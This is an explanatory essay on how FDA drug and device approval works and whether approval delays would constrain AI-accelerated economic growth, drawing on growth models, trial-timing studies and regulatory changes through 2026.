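# Will drug and device approval limit AI-accelerated innovation, and should it?

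## How drugs and devices get approved, and what the growth forecasts claim

In most countries, a company may not test a new medicine in people or sell it until a public body has reviewed evidence about it. Much the same rule applies to riskier medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the reviewing. Governments require this outside review because patients cannot judge a pill by looking at it, and a company that has spent years developing one has strong reasons to think well of it.

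Some researchers think artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Such forecasts may be too high if new treatments still take about as long to approve as they do now. The approval process may also be too slow.

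### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose chemists want to develop a pill for osteoporosis, the thinning of bone that leads to fractures in old age. They first have to find a compound among many candidates; the development funnel in FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case study, starts with tens of thousands. They then test the compound in cells and later in animals, mainly to learn whether it is poisonous and at what dose.

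Before testing the pill in people, the company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the filing contains the animal results, manufacturing information, plans for the human studies and any earlier data from people. FDA then has 30 days to review it. The agency can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the study would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but holds are rare. More often, the reviewers send comments and let the study go ahead. An ethics board independent of the researchers, called an institutional review board in the US, must also agree. It checks the study plan and what the volunteers will read before they consent.

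Human testing then runs through three phases. In phase 1, researchers give rising doses to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy, to see how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients with the disease. It provides more safety data and some signs of whether the drug works, though FDA notes that studies of this size cannot establish that it does. Phase 3, which is meant to support approval, enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients, some of whom receive the drug and some a placebo or an existing treatment. According to FDA's guide, roughly 70% of drugs move on after phase 1, 33% after phase 2 and 25–30% after phase 3. If these are successive pass rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 make it through all three phases. The percentages are rounded and undated, so they are only a rough guide.

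What counts as success in phase 3 depends partly on what the researchers measure. A clinical endpoint describes how a patient feels, functions or survives, and for the bone pill the obvious one is fractures. Fractures are uncommon, so a trial that counts them needs many patients and several years. A scanner can measure bone density in every patient, and much sooner. Density is then a surrogate endpoint, a measurable marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. But a drug may raise density without preventing fractures.

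In a June 2026 draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, FDA says it prefers clinical endpoints where they are feasible. A validated surrogate endpoint, one shown to predict the real benefit, can support regular approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, a quicker route for serious conditions. Surrogates are common in cancer drug approvals. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study of two decades of decisions on cancer drugs for adults, in which most decisions were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints.

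The law also requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades FDA generally read the plural to mean two good trials. In February 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, had announced a new default of one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Former FDA leaders raised concerns about how the two had developed and announced it. Makary and Prasad have since left those posts, but the June draft takes the same approach. Confirmatory evidence for the bone pill might come from trials of approved drugs that work in the same way.

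The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft makes a former exception the norm and may leave FDA having to justify any demand for a second trial. The statute is unchanged, and practice had shifted well before the policy did. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. Kaplan worries about what this does to the strength of the evidence.

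After finishing its trials, the company files a new drug application containing everything from the animal data to the phase 3 results, along with a proposed label. According to FDA's *Step 4*, the agency has 6 to 10 months to decide once the application is complete. A physician and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld results. FDA may ask an outside advisory committee for its opinion, and a senior official makes the decision. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs, 39 of them at the first attempt, and sent 19 rejection letters for 18 novel drugs.

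Testing continues after approval. According to *Drug Development Overview*, from the University of Florida's training programme Biotility, safety information can never be complete when a drug is approved. For example, if a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of 3,000 people taking the drug will have it. So FDA keeps collecting reports after the drug reaches pharmacies, and it may ask the company for further studies.

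### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful or useless product (a false approval) or reject a good one (a false rejection). The evidence it demands shifts the balance between these errors, as a made-up example shows.

By custom, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result that good no more than one time in forty (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). Suppose a hundred drugs reach phase 3, only ten of them work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. With one trial each, nine working drugs pass, along with about two ineffective ones (90 × 0.025 = 2.25), so about a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If the regulator requires two successful trials, ineffective drugs almost never pass (90 × 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.06), but only about eight working drugs pass instead of nine, and every company has to pay for a second trial.

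Now suppose that fifty of the hundred drugs work. If each drug gets a single trial, 45 working drugs and about one useless one pass, and a second trial adds little. The share of tested drugs that work therefore matters a great deal. That is why FDA warns in its draft that one trial at the customary threshold may not limit false positives enough when scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's mechanism. This arithmetic doesn't cover safety, which the agency judges separately by weighing benefits against risks.

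### Two devices

Most devices reach the market through a shorter process than drugs do. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and many of the simplest need no review before sale. The maker of a blood-pressure monitor with a new sensor, for example, would normally seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the monitor is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally marketed. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* lists the points of comparison, including intended use, design, materials, performance and safety. The two devices need not be identical, and the predicate need not still be on sale. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back to products sold before 28 May 1976, which never went through such a review. FDA advises makers to choose a recent predicate.

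A new artificial heart valve cannot take this route because it belongs to class III, which includes devices that support or sustain human life, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. Its maker must obtain premarket approval by showing from scratch that the valve is safe and effective. Penn State's *PMA vs 510k* describes the filing as similar in content to a new drug application, with sections on manufacturing, laboratory work and clinical studies. An outside panel of experts generally reviews a first-of-a-kind device, and FDA may extend its own review by up to 180 days if the maker submits significant new information, according to the agency's *PMA Review Process*.

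Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put 510(k) clearance at 98% of the devices that needed review before sale, with premarket approval and a small variant for rare conditions making up the other 2%. The figure is old, but it is a reason not to treat "device approval" as a single process.

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses most new medicines and the European Commission authorises them. National authorities and ethics committees decide whether clinical trials can go ahead. Companies need certificates for all but the lowest-risk devices, which they get from "notified bodies", mostly private organisations that governments designate and supervise.

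### What the growth forecasts claim

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this threshold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, as did the researcher Tom Davidson in 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed its previous maximum by 30%, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

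The case for expecting explosive growth rests on labour. A country can reinvest its output in more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. If AI systems could do most of what workers do, a country could build more of them, and some would be researchers whose inventions raise output further, which pays for still more AI researchers. Standard growth models then produce accelerating growth. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the number of AI workers might rise very quickly even without new inventions, if each is cheap enough to run, and that automating a large share of all tasks within a few years would give output a big one-time jump. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against confidence in that number.

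They also consider the objection that regulation will prevent explosive growth, and judge this unlikely. But the rules they consider are mostly rules on AI itself, such as restrictions on training very large models, bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and copyright limits on training data. They doubt that governments could enforce such rules for decades while AI gets cheaper and countries compete. Drug approval instead controls whether an invention reaches patients, and a drug company has to sell through hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, which are much easier to monitor than computers. Their doubt about enforcement therefore applies only weakly to drug approval. Their point about incentives applies better, since a country that approves good drugs sooner benefits from doing so.

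### Late, fewer, or never more than so many

A step in a process can delay output or limit how much gets through. In a bakery, the overnight rise is a delay. It postpones every loaf, but if the baker makes twice as much dough, twice as many loaves are ready to bake in the morning. The oven is a throughput limit, because it can bake only 400 loaves a day however much dough is waiting.

Drug testing involves both delays and throughput limits. Waiting two years to see whether bones break is a delay, and a hundred companies can wait at the same time. The supply of patients, trial sites and reviewers limits throughput. Longer delays can tighten that limit, because a patient who spends four years in one trial is usually not available for another.

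People who say that approval "caps" innovation may mean any of three things. Suppose AI raised the number of worthwhile new drugs that companies could bring forward from 50 a year to 500. Approval might only delay them, so that all 500 arrive each year, but starting a decade after the discoveries. It might reduce the yearly number to 300, say, because testing costs so much that companies abandon drugs with small markets; better AI would still raise that number. Or it might impose a permanent ceiling, say 150 a year, that no improvement in AI can lift. A permanent ceiling requires a limit that nobody can raise, such as the number of patients with a rare disease. A shortage of reviewers would not create one, because an agency can hire more.

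The approval counts do not show which of these applies. FDA has approved an average of about 47 novel drugs a year since 2016, but the yearly figure has ranged from 22 to 59, so the average is not a ceiling. The agency met its review deadlines for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025, so reviewers do not seem to have limited that number. They might in future if applications rose tenfold and the remaining staff had to handle them. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before.

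### Which part of the slowness is regulation

People often use "regulation" to mean everything that happens between discovery and sale. It is better to separate the regulator's own review, the evidence the regulator demands, and everything else, meaning biology, patient recruitment, contracts between companies and hospitals, and money.

Review is the shortest part of getting a drug approved. FDA puts it at 6 to 12 months, compared with 6 to 7 years for clinical trials. A new voucher scheme, which FDA says is meant to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2, could therefore save a company at most 11 months.

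The demand for evidence has a much wider effect, but that effect is hard to measure because companies would run some trials even if no law required them. Doctors, insurers and the companies' own investors all want to know whether a drug works. The rule's burden is the extra testing that companies would not otherwise do. Firms may also do more than the rule requires. FDA (2026) estimates that some companies file more manufacturing data than a first human study needs, and that they could save 6 to 12 months by filing only what is required.

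How long a trial takes often depends on both biology and the evidence regulators require. Bones thin slowly whatever any agency decides, but the regulator decides whether a company testing an osteoporosis drug must wait for fractures or can rely on bone density instead. When a disease progresses slowly, an approval rule can therefore add years to a trial, and a different rule could remove some of those years, at the risk of more false approvals.

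Two questions remain. How much does the approval process delay or limit what AI can add to medicine and to the economy as a whole? And when is the protection it provides worth that delay or limit?

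## Growth models with a step that cannot be sped up

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on a feedback loop in which AI research raises output and the extra output pays for more AI. A slow step such as drug approval might severely limit this loop, or it might be outside the loop and have little effect on it. Economists have modeled growth with slow steps, but the best-known models don't include a drug regulator.

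### The loop in numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu write a country's output as Y = A × K^β, where K is everything the country can build, including AI workers, and A is its level of technology. The exponent β measures how quickly returns diminish as K grows. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output even if A stays the same. The country can then also spend twice as much on research, which raises A, so output more than doubles. Growth speeds up as this repeats.

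New ideas get harder to find, which weakens the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from US data that technology grows by only about 3.2% a year when research spending grows by 10% a year. Growth still accelerates despite these fairly strong diminishing returns, as long as β is above 0.68.

Their second calculation does not depend on new ideas. They put the cost of enough computing hardware to do one worker's job at about $15,000, using 2023 prices and a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. A country that invests a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate, would then grow by more than 30% a year just by adding AI workers. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, as higher estimates suggest, growth falls short of 30% at those prices, though hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil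 and Besiroglu also tried a version in which investments take several years to become productive, and growth fell only slightly.

Both calculations assume that AI can do practically every task. Economists disagree mostly about what happens if it can do nearly all of them.

### A worked example of a weak link

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Economists call a part like that seal a weak link because output cannot do without it, however good everything else becomes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Every input is essential when σ is below 1, but when σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of another.

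Suppose AI can speed up 90% of an economy's tasks and cannot touch the other 10%. Call the output of the fast tasks F and the output of the slow ones S. A standard formula for total output is:

Y = [0.9 × F^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1 × S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to Y = 1 / (0.9/F + 0.1/S). At the start, F, S and Y all equal 1. If the fast tasks become 1,000 times more productive and S stays at 1, Y rises to 1 / (0.0009 + 0.1), or about 9.9. A million-fold gain adds little more, and Y stays below 10 however large F gets. The arithmetic is the same for a trip with 90 minutes of driving and 10 minutes of walking. A car that goes 1,000 times faster cuts the trip from 100 minutes to just over 10, nearly all of it walking.

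Whether a 9.9-fold rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Over 10 years it is about 26% a year, close to the usual threshold of 30%. Over 40 years it is about 6% a year, and South Korea and China have each grown faster than that for decades. A weak link of this size therefore allows near-explosive growth for a decade but not for a century.

Spending also moves towards the slow tasks, which end up taking about 99% of it in the example because everything else has become so cheap. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds the same pattern with computers. They hold about 100 million times more transistors than in the early 1970s, yet they still account for only a few percent of US income.

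The example keeps every worker in the same job, but people whose work AI takes over could move to the slow tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu allow. With ten times as many people working on the remaining 10% of tasks, those tasks yield ten times as much, and the ceiling rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. The value of σ matters just as much. The following figures show how far output can rise if 90% of tasks become free and unlimited.

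| σ | Do workers move to the slow tasks? | Ceiling on output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 10-fold | 26% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 100-fold | 58% | 12% |
| 0.3 | No | 2.7-fold | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27-fold | 39% | 9% |

Nobody knows the right σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and think values below about a third are probably too low. However, that range describes how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy. How easily one task replaces another may well be lower, because a firm can replace workers with machines by giving the machines more tasks.

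Drug testing has elements of both cases. Extra staff can run more trials at once, but they cannot shorten the time bones take to thin.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

The most detailed weak-link forecast, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), starts with US growth since 1950. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US would have lost about 87% of its later productivity growth, meaning the growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

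They then ran the model forward with σ set to 0.3, assuming that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. In the model, research improves machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The speed of this cycle depends mostly on how quickly machines improve, for which they tried two rates.

If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the rate seen across American business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The formula stops being useful before that point, but growth would be explosive by any definition before 2060. Jones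 has since raised some of these numbers, and his May 2026 slides show growth reaching 13% in the faster scenario.

In a third variation, which bears more directly on approval, Jones and Tonetti ran both versions assuming that 3% of tasks can never be automated. Growth then eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. A rule that kept one essential step at human speed forever would have the same effect. But in the slow version, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years with or without this limit. In the fast version, the two paths separate before 2060. A permanent obstacle therefore noticeably affects growth only after machines have taken over nearly everything else.

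The calibration deserves some caution because no official statistics record which tasks American firms had automated in past years. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If automation ran at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also compute a number for how strongly progress feeds on itself, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in this slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. The slow start is a more reliable result than the long-run outcome, because clearing the weak links takes decades whether the number is above or below 1.

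### What critics would change

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raised several objections to an earlier draft. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that firms can build in quantity, which would relieve the shortage of human labour directly. It draws on more than 40 years of history, mostly from before the recent jump in what AI can do. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

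The blogger behind Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about the end of the decade. After that, σ would no longer matter much, because the remaining weak links would not be human, though limits on energy would still slow growth. The blogger disagrees more about robots than about the mathematics, and thinks Jones's model would give similar growth rates if it started from the same assumptions.

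These objections seriously weaken Jones and Tonetti's argument, because in their model every weak link is a task that needs people. They apply less to the idea that drug trials are a weak link. A robot can draw blood and fill in forms, but it cannot shorten the wait to see whether a patient's cancer returns. Coey's point about aiming research at bottlenecks does apply to trials. If testing holds companies back, they have a strong incentive to find faster ways to test, such as surrogate endpoints that regulators will trust.

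Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, later modelled a loop of the kind Coey found missing, with weak links inside AI research itself. AI can speed up this research by taking on more of its tasks or by getting more work out of each chip. Tadepalli finds that progress accelerates on its own only if both happen fast enough. AI systems seem to be taking on new tasks fast enough, but the gains per chip are right at the borderline, and self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. AI research doesn't need a drug regulator's approval, so this loop could run at full speed while trials take as long as they do now.

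### Regulation in the growth models

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, and they support this by comparing two ways governments have dealt with nuclear technology. Regulation has held back nuclear energy in many countries. Arms control has been much less effective, and several countries have built nuclear weapons despite it. They expect rules on AI to turn out more like arms control, because AI promises enormous wealth and a military advantage, and no government wants to be the one without them. They also point to Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop exports of its new textile machinery. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and skilled workers anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up.

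For a new drug, though, nuclear energy looks like the better comparison. A power station needs a licence and stands in one place, and taking ten years to approve one does not help a rival country win a war. Delaying an osteoporosis pill would not help a rival win a war either. This comparison gives some reason to expect that drug approval could stay slow for decades, even if rules on AI collapse.

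*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, is the most elaborate attempt so far to link spending on AI to economic growth. Users choose how much computing power automation requires, how well AI replaces workers, and how hard it is to expand factories and data centres. The model traces investment, automation and output over time. It includes bottlenecks such as tasks that AI cannot yet do and fixed resources like land. But it leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI hardware and software, so it contains no new drugs, materials or farming methods. It also leaves out regulation, though Epoch mentions rules that might keep AI out of certain occupations, such as law, as a possible later addition.

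*GATE* therefore cannot show how much drug approval would slow growth. It does show that a forecast of rapid growth need not rely on medical progress, because the growth in *GATE* comes from adding AI workers. A stricter or looser FDA would not change the model's results.

### Will AI spread slowly anyway?

Approval matters less to growth if AI spreads slowly for other reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. On this view, drug approval is one of many constraints on growth, and loosening it alone would not do much for the economy.

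Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap between invention and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median date for machines actually doing all jobs was 2116, 69 years later. But the second date had moved 48 years closer since the survey a year earlier, and different wordings can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Actual use also gives some reason to doubt that adoption will be slow. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems each week. Many of them may be drafting emails, though, which changes an economy much less than reorganising a factory does.

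Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts and others between October 2025 and February 2026. In the fastest of the survey's three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, reports the answers of the 69 economists. They gave the fastest scenario a 14% chance. They expected growth of about 2.5% a year, or 3.5% in the fastest scenario. For growth in 2050 in that scenario, their typical range was 1% to 7%, and even the top of that range is far from explosive.

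Economists who explained their growth forecasts mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, political instability, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They also thought faster scientific research was the most likely way for AI to raise GDP. Karger and colleagues had asked all respondents to consider that regulation could delay the use of AI, so the forecasts include some allowance for such delays, but nobody can tell how much. The survey also asked about six policies, including job retraining and a tax on computing power, but none concerned the approval of drugs or other products.

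Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive. One would expect weak links to matter for those effects.

### Does medicine hold back the rest of the economy?

Health care takes up nearly a fifth of US spending, but most of that pays for staff, buildings and administration. Prescription drugs and medical devices come to roughly 3% of output, and a percentage point or two either way would not change the argument.

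Jones and Tonetti give a simple formula for how much output would rise if one part of the economy became free and unlimited while the rest stayed as it is. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and they find that making it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. If AI made all approved drugs and devices free and unlimited, the same formula gives a gain of only about 3%, or a little over 1% with σ at 0.3.

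The reverse calculation looks more alarming, because in theory a small slow sector could hold back the whole economy. If drugs and devices stayed exactly as they are while everything else became free and unlimited, output could rise at most 33-fold with σ at 0.5, and about 4.5-fold with σ at 0.3. Spread over a decade, a 4.5-fold rise is about 16% a year, well short of explosive growth.

Approval holds back new products, but a company can make ten times as many of its approved pills without running another set of trials. Robots could staff hospitals and AI could read scans, though some of those machines would need clearance as devices. The weak-link calculation assumes a sector whose output cannot grow, whereas medical output can grow a great deal under the approval process, even though improvements arrive late. The rest of the economy can also grow without new drugs, since software firms,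 mines and car factories can all expand while patients take the medicines they take now.

Better health could still raise output by keeping people at work for longer. This effect might be large in today's economy, but it shrinks in scenarios with explosive growth because AI does most of the work in them.

Approval therefore seems unlikely to be the step that stops explosive growth. It would still matter a great deal to patients, because GDP counts what people pay for a pill but not the extra years they live because of it. Jones uses a common rule of thumb that values preventing one death at $10 million. By that measure, a drug that lowers a person's risk of dying by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to that person, more than a year of US output per head, but if it sells for $500, GDP records only $500. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*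 (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI, suggests that gains in health may matter more for human well-being than gains in output.

Medicine has its own version of the loop, and approval slows it. FDA's figures imply that trials and review take roughly seven years. Suppose the stock of useful treatments known to laboratories grows by 3% a year, and each one reaches patients seven years after its discovery. Patients then have about 81% of the treatments laboratories know. If AI raises that growth to 30% a year and the delay stays at seven years, patients have about 16%. The stock available to patients would also grow by 30% a year, ten times the earlier rate, but the gap between what scientists know and what doctors can prescribe would be much wider.

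## Where the time goes in drug development

The seven-year delay in that example came from FDA's round figures. In most studies of actual drugs, the time from first human test to approval was eight to ten years, after several years in the laboratory. AI can most easily shorten the laboratory years, and a regulator can shorten its own review, so the gain from either depends on how much of the total time that stage takes.

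### Stage by stage

Researchers know least about the laboratory years, because companies do not have to publish when they start looking for a drug. Kimmitt and Vieira's literature review, *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (2020), found few estimates. The most detailed comes from Paul and colleagues (2010), who combined data from 13 large companies with Eli Lilly's records. Their model allows 5.5 years in total, with one year to find compounds that act on the intended target in the body, 18 months to pick out the promising ones, two years to improve them, and one year for the last safety tests before human trials. *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a report from the US think tank ITIF, gives five to six years.

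Trials are better documented. Kimmitt and Vieira summarise DiMasi and colleagues (2016), who studied drugs from the 50 largest companies, and two studies that used much larger databases, Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) and Pammolli and colleagues (2020). *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* quotes newer averages. All figures below are in years.

| Study | Data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review |
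|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Model of large companies | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| DiMasi and colleagues | 50 largest companies, averages | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Wong, Siah and Lo | Trials, 2005–2015 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 | – |
| Pammolli and colleagues | Projects, 2010–2013, medians | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* | 2011–2020, averages | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

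Pammolli's figures are far below the rest, partly because a few very slow projects raise an average much more than a median. DiMasi's three phases add up to 116 months, but drugs took only 81 months on average to get from the first human test to the application, because companies often start one phase before finishing the previous one.

Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, used dates from FDA documents to study 405 new drugs approved from 2010 to 2020. The median time from first human test to approval was 8.3 years. The fastest, the lung cancer drug osimertinib, took 2.7 years, and the slowest took more than 20.

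*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs approved from 2015 to 2022. The median clinical development time, including FDA review, was 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of the agency's programmes for speeding up development and 8.3 years for the others. Review took only about one of those years in both groups.

IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports a median development time of 10 years for 2025 (IQVIA 2026). It may define the start and end of development differently from the source of the 8.3-year figure, so the rise from 8.3 to 10 years is weak evidence that development has slowed. All these totals leave out drugs that failed.

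### Review got faster and trials did not

FDA review used to be a much larger part of the wait. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to 9.9 months after 2012.

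Longer trials used up the time saved by faster review. Human testing took about 50 months in the 1970s, about 75 in the 1980s and 92.5 in 1994–95, before falling to 63 in 2000–01 (Reichert 2003, cited by Kimmitt and Vieira). Researchers at Tufts University found that review averaged 1.1 years in 2005–07, but trials and review together still took about eight years (Medical Xpress, *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review*, 2009).

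The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites an average of 89.8 months for trials in 2014–2018, up from 83.1 in 2008–2013. Brown and colleagues saw no trend between 2010 and 2020. Aitken's *Evolution of drug development* (2024) found that trials became shorter between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, while the gaps between them grew.

Between trials, a company analyses its results, raises money, consults regulators and plans the next trial. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* puts these gaps at 32 months per drug at their pandemic peak in 2022 and 17 months in 2024. They grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). By these figures, a drug spends about twice as long between trials as under FDA review.

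Brown and colleagues found that review took 829 days longer, more than two years, when FDA turned an application down the first time. About 15% of the novel drugs FDA approved in 2025 had needed more than one attempt. Averaged over all approved drugs, the delay is about four months, though companies spend much of that time repairing weak applications.

### What fills the trial years

A trial needs hospitals to run it, patients to join it, and time for the drug to make a measurable difference. Regulators affect all three, but to very different degrees.

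**Waiting for outcomes.** The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026) describes the trial behind giredestrant, a breast cancer pill FDA approved that week. The trial compared 2,084 patients on giredestrant with 2,086 on standard treatment. After three years, 92.4% of the giredestrant group were alive and free of invasive cancer, against 89.6% of the standard treatment group. Most patients did well on either treatment, so a few months of follow-up could not have shown that difference.

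**Recruitment.** Suppose a trial takes two years to recruit its patients and has to follow each of them for three years. It lasts five years, because the last patient joins two years after the first. Recruiting twice as fast would save one year, and instant recruitment would save two.

McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* calls enrolment the biggest opportunity to speed up trials, because treatment times are often fixed and the best companies need only about two months to set up a trial. The IQVIA Institute agrees. Both firms sell services to drug makers, but research on rare diseases gives their view some independent support. Brown and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took 1.5 years longer than others, even though their trials are smaller, and they suggest that difficulty finding patients is one reason.

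**Site start-up and contracts.** Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, tracked hospitals in nine large heart trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. A typical hospital took 255 days from receiving the final study plan to enrolling its first patient. Ethics approval and the related paperwork took 132 days and the contract took 143, with the two mostly overlapping. The best tenth of hospitals went from study plan to first patient in 106 days.

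Goyal and colleagues also found that about half the hospitals finished the contract first and then took another 30 days to complete the ethics paperwork. The other hospitals finished the contract last. Abolishing ethics review would therefore have saved about a month at half the hospitals and nothing at the rest. Better-organised review might save much of that time. Hospitals that used a central ethics board took 199 days in all, against 287 for those that used a local board, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

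Smaller studies also point to contracts as a source of delay. At the University of South Florida, according to *Activating clinical trials*, the administrative work took 77 days on average, and the slowest parts were negotiating the contract (55 days) and the budget (46 days). *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes one device trial at four children's hospitals, where an average of 64 weeks passed between the company's first contact and the first enrolment. Contract talks alone averaged 41 weeks. Because the quickest hospitals can start while others negotiate, these delays don't add week for week to a trial's length.

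The best clue to how much time regulators' evidence requirements add comes from accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints. After adjusting for other factors, Brown and colleagues found that this route was associated with development times 3.0 years shorter (plausible range 1.5 to 4.5), against a typical 9.1 years. The drugs that use it treat serious diseases, often cancers, and some would have moved quickly anyway. Companies must also confirm the benefit later, so part of the testing moves to after approval. Three years is a rough guide to how much time a believable surrogate can save.

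Some delays are hard to attribute to any one party. *Why clinical trials are inefficient*, by the blogger learninghealthadam, describes how companies send people to check every number from a trial against the hospital's original records. This accounts for 25–40% of trial costs, and FDA has advised against it for more than ten years. The blogger argues that companies still do it because they cannot be sure what a particular FDA reviewer will accept, and because managers gain little by saving money but may lose their careers if a drug fails. No rule requires the checking, but companies might drop it if they did not need FDA's approval.

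Experience can reduce this kind of caution. Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor went from FDA filing to approval in 1,043 days, without accelerated approval. The company's three earlier drugs for the disease each took more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues attribute the faster timeline to experience and reduced regulatory uncertainty. The drug's large effect probably helped too.

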